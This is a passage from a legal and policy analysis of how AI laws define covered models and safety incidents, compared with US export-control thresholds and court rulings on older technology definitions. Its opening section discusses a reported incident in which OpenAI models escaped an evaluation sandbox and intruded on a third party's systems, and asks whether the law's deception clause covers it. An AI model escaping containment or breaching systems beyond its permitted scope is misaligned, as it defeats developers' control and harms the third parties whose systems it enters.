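3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
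4. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

No one reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale, so only the fourth category could apply. That category requires no actual harm. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the limits of the law, which it describes as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

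Arnold and Llerena also doubt that the exclusion applies, but they note that the models may have used every means they could find without trying to hide it, which might not be deception. They think a material increase in catastrophic risk would be even harder to show, because the incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm. A regulator could respond that the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that a real intrusion is strong evidence of that danger. The regulator would still have to connect the intrusion to a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

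The incident definition is therefore the best-supported explanation. Under that definition, OpenAI probably would not have had to file a report even if every model had been far above the compute threshold. Legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Arnold and Llerena write that New York and Illinois define the term identically, so a similar incident after their laws take effect in January 2027 would raise the same doubts.

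### OpenAI's request and the state's proposals

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These would include conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

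This wording would fix the main problem with the incident definition, because it requires neither an injury nor deception of the developer. The word "could" might also cover a failed attempt. But the request still concerns frontier models, so it would not help if the models in a future incident were below the compute threshold.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems. Kimura argues that the extra staff and monitoring would be hard for smaller developers to afford and would protect OpenAI from competition, though the safeguards may also be necessary. His objection is fairly weak while the threshold is 10^26, because few small companies can afford such a training run. It would be stronger if California adopted both OpenAI's request and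 Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25.

State officials have since recommended going further, though their proposals are not yet law. The recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting.

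The Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. This separate review could miss the problem because "critical safety incident" is not among the listed terms.

### Definitions, exemptions and regulated acts

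A system can be outside a law because of what it is, because an exemption applies, or because its developer has not yet done what the law regulates. The reason affects what the developer has to watch for later.

| Why the rules do not apply | Example | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope definition | Chess engine in the EU | The developer adds a trained neural network |
| Regulated category | Cheaper chatbot in California | Further training takes it above 10^26 |
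| Research exemption | Protein predictor built only for research in the EU | A company sells it to hospitals for choosing treatments |
| Defence exemption | Model used only by an army in the EU | A civilian agency starts using it |
| Open-source exemption | Mathematics model released under a free licence in the EU | A company puts it on the market for grading school exams |
| Regulated act | Model in testing in China | The developer opens it to the public |

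The EU exemptions in the table come from Article 2 of the AI Act. The research exemption applies to systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The defence exemption requires exclusively military, defence or national security use, so a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still comply for its public customers. The open-source exemption covers AI systems except those that are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or carry transparency duties, so the travel agent's developer could not avoid Article 50 by publishing the code.

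At its first reading, the Russian bill allowed federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for using large foundation models in defence, state security, policing, diplomacy and public administration, but it did not exempt defence. California excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of "catastrophic risk", but a company that supplies the government is still a frontier developer. California also treats open release as deployment, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. Giving outside testers access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

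The distinction also affects litigation. A company that claims an exemption usually has to show that it meets the conditions, and EU courts generally read exceptions narrowly. If the company instead disputes that its system meets the definition, it can argue that the authority has not shown that the law applies.

The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. But a provider's duty to notify the Commission can arise as soon as it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations. These provisions are most consistent if the duty applies only to developers who intend to market the model. A laboratory that trains a model only for its own experiments would then not have to notify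 the Commission, but it would need to reconsider once it planned a release.

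## Export controls as a record of numerical thresholds going out of date

US export law set numerical thresholds for fast-changing technology decades before any legislature set one for AI models, so it has a long record of revising them. In the 1990s the Commerce Department required a licence to export a "high-performance computer", which it defined by speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the machine's design. According to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a higher figure meant more raw performance in principle but did not show how well a machine would run a particular program.

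### The limits from 1992 to 2002

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the export limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. The United States needed Japan's cooperation for an early revision because the two countries had agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales. When the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500.

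From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The most disputed group was "tier 3", about 50 countries that included Russia, China, India and Israel. In the table, the limits from October 1995 on are for civilian buyers in tier 3. The machine speeds come from official reports and testimony to Congress.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Intel 386 chip: about 6 |
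| 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Leading chips in 1998: about 500 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | New Intel chip: about 1,700; Apple desktop: about 2,700 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Fastest mass-market chip that August: 3,000–4,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-chip machine expected in early 2001: 26,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Itanium chip: 6,500; server with 32 of them: 190,000 |

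Between October 1995 and January 2002 the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, an average of one doubling about every 16 months. The government left the limit unchanged for almost four years, then raised it five times in 30 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer.

Officials based these figures mainly on what manufacturers were about to sell. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that officials had set the limit of 28,000 MTOPS just above the 26,000 they expected from the next eight-chip machines. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) acknowledged that the security agencies could find no definite speed at which a computer became useful to a foreign military. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Deputy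 Defense Secretary John Hamre said that engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine. A slower computer could do the same work by running longer.

The limit therefore reflected which computers the government thought it could still control, more than which were dangerous. The law required the President to address every significant military use of the computers that a new limit would free from control. GAO found that the August 2000 justification covered 22 applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit.

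### The waiting period and the Apple desktop

Until 1997 the executive branch could change the limits by regulation. Congress then intervened, after American companies shipped powerful computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to military users in China. Section 1211 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, reproduced in the U.S. Code, set a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a faster machine to any tier 3 country. If one of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise the threshold, the President had to send Congress a written justification and then wait 180 days.

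The government now had both licence limits and a notification threshold, and could change the licence limits much faster. On 1 July 1999 President Clinton announced increases in both. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, raised the licence limit for civilian buyers to 12,300 on 3 August. The notification threshold had to stay at 2,000 until late January 2000, when it would rise to 6,500.

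Apple released its G4 desktop in September, in the middle of the wait. At a House Committee on Armed Services hearing, published as *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000), an industry witness put its speed at about 2,700 MTOPS and called it the first single-processor personal computer above 2,000 MTOPS. An Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) said there were more than 50 countries where Apple could not market the G4 until January. In a letter that Esther Dyson, a technology writer and investor, passed to a mailing list, a correspondent worried that a delay of 60 to 90 days would send Russian customers to the grey market.

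The law did not ban the G4. An exporter could sell a machine of that speed to a civilian buyer in Russia without a licence, but had to give notice and identify the final user. That was a small burden for a company selling a $250,000 computer to a known institute, but a large one for a company whose desktops passed through several distributors before reaching a customer. The industry witness, Dan Hoydysh of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, said that some members had lost sales and others had "dumbed down" products to bring them below the threshold.

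The notification rule stopped some sales. GAO's Harold Johnson told the same hearing that exporters had proposed 938 exports between February 1998 and March 1999. Officials let 828 go ahead without a licence and required licence applications for 101. They approved 16 applications, denied six and returned 79 without action, which in effect blocked those sales. Gary Milhollin, who ran a project on nuclear arms control, argued that three or four notices a day were no burden on anyone. He pointed out that the industry had predicted in 1995 that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be widely available by 1997, but that they still were not in 1999.

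Milhollin's evidence supports keeping a notification rule, but it is less useful for choosing the threshold. The notices in GAO's sample came from a period when few machines exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Once ordinary desktops exceeded that level, a rule written to reveal unusual sales would have covered routine ones too.

The waiting period also encouraged officials to set limits for a market that did not yet exist. Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the government had relaxed controls on the basis of expected sales, not actual ones (*Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). This is hard to avoid when a new limit takes six months to come into force and must then last for a while. The old limit is too strict during the wait, and the new one is too loose if the expected products arrive late.

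In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, but the revision that the President had announced that August still did not take full effect until the following fiscal year, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report. Later delays came partly from preparing the justification. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) put a package of international changes into American law in September 2010 but left out the new computer limit, agreed nine months earlier, because the President had not yet reported to Congress. The requirement still led to reports for two later notices that raised the limit, Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

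Duties tied to an old threshold could remain in force after the threshold was replaced. The 1997 law required officials to check that exported computers were where they were supposed to be. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections in China were overdue, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

### Why the unit changed in 2006

Raising the limit could not fix the problems with MTOPS itself, which a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded was a poor basis for export controls. GAO reported that by 2000 people were linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single machine. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Buyers could also order a machine well below 2,000 MTOPS and add processors later to take it past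 5,000. Clusters were harder to run than a purpose-built supercomputer, but licensing individual machines did not prevent people from building them.

The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than ten years after the study. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short, low-precision numbers. Cheap chips had become very good at these operations for multimedia, so the formula overstated their scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary chips from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which the government considered more important for national security.

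The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on long numbers and gives each type of machine a different weight:

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and the first limit was 0.75. A vector machine therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. California's AI law counts operations on short and long numbers equally, which is the feature that caused trouble in the old formula.

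Forty states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on technology with military uses, had agreed to the change in December 2005. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document how they arrived at 0.75. The new limit also removed controls on 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 increase. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that such systems lasted only three to six years. GAO answered that a machine the United States no longer wanted could still be useful to another country's military.

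While converting the old figures, the bureau found that a rule on processing certain licence applications still referred to 500 MTOPS, although the main limit had passed that level in the 1990s. Its staff had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure. Another provision set a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the Intel 386, and the bureau simply converted it to the new unit.

### Encryption keys

The United States also limited encryption exports by the length of the secret key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. From 1992, software with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick approval for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values.

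Companies designed products to fit the export limits. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. IBM used 64-bit keys in the international edition of Lotus Notes but gave the National Security Agency 24 bits of each key, so the agency had to find only 40 bits while anyone else had to find all 64.

Faster computers made encryption products below the key-length limit less secure, rather than pushing more products over the limit as they had with MTOPS. In January 1997 a Berkeley student used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow exports with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, by companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit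 key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

At the end of 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it allowed most commercial software with keys of any length after a technical review. The ceiling ended because a limit low enough to help American intelligence agencies also made the software unsafe to buy. However, 56 bits stayed in the control list as the threshold for the special encryption rules.

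### Advanced chips since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that met two conditions:

1. The chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips.
2. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to at least 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, met both conditions. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second and performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992 when 312 is multiplied by the bit length. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. This reduction was enough to avoid the threshold because the test required both conditions. Nvidia did the same with the H800, a version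 of the faster H100.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the first condition. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance, calculated much as before, was at least 4,800. A chip scoring at least 1,600 also needed one if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. The density test addressed buyers' ability to combine many small parts to do the work of a large one, a problem GAO had described in 2000. Some weaker chips fell into a lower tier, for which exporters had to notify the bureau 25 days before shipping.

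No statute made the bureau wait, but the A800 still stayed legal to export for about a year, about twice as long as the 180-day wait that had caused problems in 1999. Officials had to notice the new product, agree on a better measure and write the rule, so a power to amend quickly is useful only if someone is monitoring the market and is prepared to use it.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. It performed 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the lower tier began. At that score, a density of 3.2 would also have put it in the tier, but its density was about 2.9. The H20 had very fast memory, which matters for running AI models and which none of the tests measured. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20, and chips with similar memory or connection speeds, needed a licence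 anyway. In July it said it would grant the licences.

In January 2026 the bureau added a higher threshold for exports to China. Chips that scored below 21,000 and moved less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory became eligible for case-by-case review instead of presumed refusal. Nvidia's H200, which scored about 15,800, qualified. These chips still needed a licence, so the scope of the control had not changed, but officials had become more willing to grant one. In little more than three years the rules had used four measures: connection speed, processing performance, density and memory speed.

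### Where the comparison with AI models fails

An inspector can check a chip's speed by testing it, or by comparing it with an identical chip, without asking how the manufacturer made it. The finished file of a model's parameters does not record how much compute the developer used to train it. A regulator can count the parameters in the file but needs the developer's records to tell whether the model is above a compute threshold.

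In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to combine the two approaches in a rule controlling exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply. An official who intercepted a file of these parameters could not have told from its contents that the rule applied.

A chip company also has to give up more performance than an AI developer to stay below a threshold. Nvidia had to slow the A800's connections and most of the H20's processing to sell those chips in China. An AI developer with a more efficient training method can stay below a compute threshold without making its model worse, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests. The history of chip controls may therefore understate how easily a capable AI model can stay below a numerical limit.

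The main argument for raising the computer limits applies poorly to AI safety laws. An export control is meant to keep a product from certain buyers, and it achieves little once they can get an equivalent elsewhere. A duty to test a model or report an accident still serves its purpose when other companies have similar models. Wide availability may even strengthen the case for such a duty, though it also means more companies have to bear the cost.

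## Earlier technology definitions in court

Judges have had to apply older technology laws to products that the drafters did not foresee. Some of those laws depended on a comparison with something already regulated, some on a technique and some on what a device could do, so the disputes resemble those that AI definitions are likely to cause. The cases below illustrate how definitions can fail, but not how often they do. People contest a definition in court when the stakes are high and the text can be read two ways, and definitions that work well rarely reach a supreme court.

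### Drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones

In the 1980s underground chemists were evading American drug law by slightly altering the molecules of banned drugs. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. It treats an "analogue" intended for human consumption as if it were on schedule I, the strictest list of controlled drugs. The definition has three clauses:

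1. The substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on schedule I or II.
2. Its effect on the central nervous system is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug.
3. The person in question represents or intends it to have such an effect.

The text has an "or" between the second and third clauses and no connecting word after the first. The House version had an "and" after the first clause, but Congress dropped it from the final text without explanation. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), prosecutors argued that a substance had to meet only one of the clauses. Judge Babcock of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado rejected this because it would make caffeine an analogue, and powdered sugar too if a dealer claimed it was cocaine. He held that a substance must meet the first clause and at least one of the others. When a similar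 case reached the Supreme Court in 2015, the government accepted his reading, but only for that case.

A missing "and" could cause the same problem in an AI law. Section 238(g), the 2018 US definition, covers a system that fits any of its five entries. Lawyers read Russia's six conditions for a large foundation model as cumulative, so a model must meet all six. If a court read them as alternatives, the billion-parameter minimum would not exclude a smaller model that met any other condition.

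The drug in the Colorado case was AET, which the Upjohn company had sold as an antidepressant in the 1960s. Damon Forbes and the other defendants had allegedly bought it from a chemical supplier that still sold it legally by mail. Prosecutors compared it with DMT and DET, two hallucinogens on schedule I. One Drug Enforcement Administration chemist testified that the structures were substantially similar because all three drugs belong to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist disagreed because AET differs from the other two in a part of the molecule called the amine group. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists could not agree on a method for judging similarity.

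Under the US Constitution, a law is void for vagueness if it gives people no fair warning of what it forbids or lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Babcock found both faults in the definition as applied to AET. The same prosecutors' office had declined to charge Forbes in 1990 because the chemists disagreed, and Forbes had obtained a copy of the report explaining that decision. In Babcock's view, only the prosecutors and their choice of chemist had changed by 1992.

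The judge contrasted the case with one about a woman who had re-entered a military base after the authorities banned her. The law in that case was valid because she could have found out where the base's boundary was. A training-compute threshold is more like that boundary, because a developer can check its own records, even if it disputes which operations count. It cannot similarly check whether a program's results are "comparable" to an accountant's, since experts could reasonably choose different accountants, tasks and tolerances. If an American legislature copied the Russian wording into a criminal law, a defendant with a borderline product could rely on Babcock's reasoning.

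The owner of a frontier chatbot probably could not use the AET ruling to challenge a legal definition of AI as vague, because the ruling concerned only that drug. Courts have usually upheld the analogue definition for other drugs, and by 2003 every federal appeals court that had considered a vagueness challenge to it had rejected the challenge. American courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is a civil fine and the defendant is a business that can ask the regulator for advice.

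The definition came to cover more drugs after the Colorado ruling, though its wording stayed the same. When the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia decided *United States v. Klecker* (2002), AET was itself on schedule I, and prosecutors were using it as the comparison for another drug, AMT. Each drug that officials add to the schedules brings a new set of similar molecules within the definition. The EU's test for general-purpose models with systemic risk also uses a comparison that changes over time, since it covers models that match the most advanced ones. But the EU's test becomes harder to meet as the most advanced models improve, while the analogue test becomes easier to meet as the schedules grow.

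### What a seller has to know

Babcock was also concerned that the government did not have to prove that defendants knew a drug was similar to a banned one. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed what defendants must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders that produced effects like those of cocaine. He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". The trial judge told the jury that it was enough for McFadden to have knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effects and intended people to consume it.

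The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The government had to prove either that McFadden knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the act. The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict. They also rejected a vagueness argument, partly because requiring knowledge reduces vagueness by narrowing the law and limiting prosecutors' discretion.

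Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough. He asked readers to guess which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. The answer is hydrocodone, but someone could sell it knowing exactly what it is without knowing that the law restricts it.

For AI, the second kind of knowledge would be easy to prove under some definitions and hard under others. A developer knows roughly how much compute its model took, but it may not know whether the model's results match a person's until someone compares them. Punishing only knowing breaches would therefore give developers a reason not to run that comparison, unless the law also required testing or punished negligence. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent breaches.

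Some of McFadden's labels said that the contents were "not for human consumption", and others listed controlled substances and said the product contained none of them or their analogues. This wording came from the act, so it could suggest that he knew about the law he was trying to avoid. Russia's definition of a large foundation model depends partly on whether a program is "intended" for human-level work. A developer might add a notice that its model is not intended for such work, but if its advertisements promise the opposite, an agency could use the notice as evidence that the developer knew the definition and tried to avoid it.

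Neither case settled what "substantially similar" means. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) raised the analogue definition before the Supreme Court on behalf of two defendants, 38 years after Congress enacted it.

### Aereo and its thousands of antennas

In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court made a comparison that was not in the statute. Copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to perform their works publicly, which since 1976 has included transmitting a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". Congress added those words because the Court had ruled in 1968 and 1974 that early cable companies, which put up large antennas and ran wires to subscribers' homes, did not "perform" the programmes they carried.

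Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet, a few seconds behind the live signal. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned that person one of thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse, saved a separate copy of the programme and streamed the copy to that subscriber only. Even subscribers watching the same programme at the same time each had their own antenna and copy.

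Aereo argued that it only supplied equipment, like a shop that sells aerials and video recorders, and that its subscribers did the performing. It added that a transmission to one person is private, however many such transmissions there are. The broadcasters replied that Aereo was doing what cable companies do, and six justices agreed. Justice Breyer's opinion relied on Aereo's "overwhelming likeness" to the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover in 1976. He reasoned that the small antennas and personal copies made no difference to subscribers or broadcasters, and that if they made a legal difference, any cable company could escape the law by installing the same equipment.

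Justice Scalia, writing for the three dissenters, called this an improvised "looks-like-cable-TV" standard that would "sow confusion for years to come". He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. The customers choose what to copy, so the shop does not do the copying, though it may be liable in other ways. If Aereo had found a loophole, he argued, it was up to Congress to close it. The majority tried to limit the confusion by leaving open how the law applied to cloud storage and other services not before the Court.

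Aereo's likeness to cable companies did not entitle it to their legal benefits. Cable systems can retransmit broadcasts without the owners' permission if they pay a fee set under the statute. Aereo asked for the same treatment after it lost, but the trial court refused in October 2014, holding that a company can perform publicly, as cable companies do, without being a "cable system". Aereo filed for bankruptcy the next month. A product can therefore resemble its comparator for the purposes of one provision and not another. This matters for Russia's definition of AI if other statutes borrow it, as the lower house hopes they will.

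Breyer's reasoning would work against developers who change a system's design only to avoid an AI law. Suppose a company splits a powerful model to stay below a compute threshold, or rewrites a regression as a points table. A judge who followed Breyer would ask whether customers and the people affected would notice any difference, while one who followed Scalia would apply the text and leave it to the legislature to close the gap. The wording also matters, because "any device or process" made it easier for the majority to disregard the antennas. A threshold of 10^26 operations leaves much less room to argue that a system is covered by its similarity to others that are.

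The majority also had an unusually clear point of comparison. Two earlier judgments described how the cable systems of the 1960s and 1970s worked, and Congress had amended the act in response to those judgments. There is no such description of "human intellectual activity", so a court applying Breyer's method to the Russian or Kazakh definition would first have to decide what the machine is supposed to resemble.

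### The autodialer and the smartphone

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to mobile phones made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. The act defines this as equipment with the "capacity" to "store or produce" numbers to call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Telemarketers were using such machines to dial random numbers, including those of emergency services, and to call consecutive numbers, which could tie up every line in a business at once. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for at least $500, and up to three times as much if the breach was wilful or knowing.

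Telemarketers later switched to calling lists of real customers, which did not require a number generator. They used "predictive dialers", which estimate when a sales agent will be free and place calls in time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, ruled in 2003 and 2008 that predictive dialers were autodialers. In 2015 it also ruled that a device's "capacity" includes functions that users could add with software, because it feared that little or no modern dialling equipment would otherwise fit the definition.

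In *ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (2018), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's 2015 interpretation of "autodialer." Anyone can download an app that makes a smartphone dial random numbers, so every smartphone was an autodialer on the FCC's reading. The FCC also held that the law's restrictions applied to calls from such a device even if the caller never used its autodialer functions. A person who got a new acquaintance's number from a friend and texted her a party invitation could therefore have broken federal law. Congress had been concerned about hundreds of thousands of telemarketers, but the FCC's reading would have covered hundreds of millions of ordinary callers.

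The FCC told the court that it had not finally decided whether smartphones were covered. The judges replied that this would make the FCC's ruling worse, because nobody could tell how to apply it. The FCC had acknowledged that a theoretical possibility of modification was not enough for a device to be covered, but its only example of an excluded device was a rotary-dial telephone. It had also contradicted itself about whether a device must be able to generate random or sequential numbers. The court thought the FCC might be allowed to adopt either view, but not both in the same order.

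Capability thresholds for AI raise the same question about "capacity". The D.C. Circuit thought the distinction between "present" and "potential" capacity didn't help much, because even a phone with a built-in autodialer mode needs someone to press a button. It asked how much work it would take to make a device function as an autodialer, from flipping a switch to completely rebuilding the equipment. An AI model's abilities also depend on what people add, as with Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors. A law that covers models "capable of" some dangerous task would have to specify whether regulators should test the model as sold, with simple additions, or after months of expert work.

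A word like "capacity" can also cause fewer problems if the rule regulates a narrower act. One FCC commissioner had argued in dissent that the ban should apply only when a caller uses the autodialer functions. On that view, it would hardly matter that every smartphone met the definition. The companies had not raised this point, so the court did not decide it. AI legislators can likewise define AI broadly and attach the duties to particular uses, as the EU does with hiring and credit scoring.

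In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a system must use a random or sequential number generator to count as an autodialer. Facebook had sent Noah Duguid text messages warning of an attempted login to his account, although he had no Facebook account, and he could not get the messages to stop. Facebook's system stored phone numbers and sent messages automatically, but it did not generate numbers at random or in sequence.

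The Court had to decide whether the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both verbs, "store" and "produce", or only to "produce". Duguid argued that it applied only to "produce", which would have made any equipment that stored and dialled numbers an autodialer. All the justices ruled for Facebook, though Justice Alito did not join the main opinion. That opinion reasoned that the phrase naturally applied to both verbs because it followed a short clause in which they shared an object, and a comma separated it from that clause. Duguid's reading would also have covered virtually every modern mobile phone. Courthouse News reported that Justice Sotomayor likened his reading to using a chainsaw where Congress had meant to use a scalpel.

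Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", meaning one that would soon be out of date, and that Facebook's reading would leave the act with little to regulate. Sotomayor replied that this might be true, but that the Court could not rewrite the act to update it and Duguid's "quarrel is with Congress". SCOTUSblog calls this reply perhaps the most important point in the opinion.

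Drafters who define AI by technique run the same risk. Russia's category of large foundation models requires training on datasets, and the American statute of 2020 requires a system to build models through automated analysis. Both descriptions fit today's frontier systems. If developers built equally capable systems without these techniques, a court that followed Sotomayor's approach would hold that the law didn't cover them, however dangerous they were. The EU's 2021 draft would have reduced this risk by letting the Commission update its list of techniques.

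The 1991 act's restriction on calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" has lasted better. It describes what the person answering hears, not how the caller produced it. The decision for Facebook left this restriction in place, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that it covers AI-generated voices, although a court could still disagree about the word "artificial". China's generative AI measures also define the technology by its output, so they may be similarly durable.

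### Plant breeding and the long safety record

EU judges took a different approach to a law that new techniques had made outdated. Directive 2001/18 requires a risk assessment before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment or sells it. It defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material "has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally". An annex exempts organisms produced by certain techniques, including mutagenesis, which causes mutations in an organism's own genes instead of inserting genes from another species.

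When the EU adopted the directive, breeders had been exposing plants to radiation or chemicals for decades to cause mutations, then selecting the useful results. Scientists later developed directed mutagenesis, which uses genetic engineering to change a chosen part of the genome. The annex referred simply to "mutagenesis", so on its face it exempted the new methods too.

A French farmers' union and eight environmental groups challenged this in 2015. They argued that the new methods could produce herbicide-resistant crops with the same risks as crops containing foreign genes. The French government replied that the alleged risks came from the way farmers grew the crops, and that the mutations resembled those that occur spontaneously or result from older methods. France's highest administrative court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

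In *Judgment of the Court* (2018), Case C-528/16, the European Court of Justice first held that all organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, because radiation, chemicals and genetic engineering all alter genes in ways that do not occur naturally. It then narrowed the directive's exemption for mutagenesis, reasoning that exceptions to protective rules must be read strictly and that the word "mutagenesis" did not settle which methods the legislature meant. The court relied on recital 17, which says that the directive should not apply to techniques that people have conventionally used in a number of applications and that "have a long safety record". The exemption therefore did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. The precautionary principle supported this reading, since nobody had established the new methods' risks with certainty.

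The ruling dismayed many scientists, according to EU Law Analysis (2018). One of them, Professor Jansson, photographed a gene-edited cabbage he had grown before and after the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he said. The scientists' strongest objection is that two plants with the same mutation can have different legal status because one breeder used radiation and the other used gene editing. The judges answered that directed methods let breeders produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers, so the process could affect the overall risk even if two plants were identical.

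The ruling is the best available guide to how the Court might read the EU AI Act, because both laws are meant to protect health and safety and both have recitals that limit a broad definition. It suggests that the judges would not accept age alone as enough evidence that an AI technique is safe, which weakens the Commission's proposal to consider whether a system has been in use "for many years". A lender defending its regression model could respond that the AI Act contains no exemption for the Court to read strictly, and that the model is not an AI system in the first place. The Court would still read the definition in light of the Act's purpose.

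The European judgment and *Duguid* also show that much depends on the court. Both laws named a technique. The American justices held to the technique in the text, which left newer equipment outside the law, while the European judges relied on the law's purpose to keep newer methods within its scope. Part of the difference is that the American case concerned the definition itself and the European one an exemption. But *Aereo* shows that American judges also reason from purpose when the text allows it.

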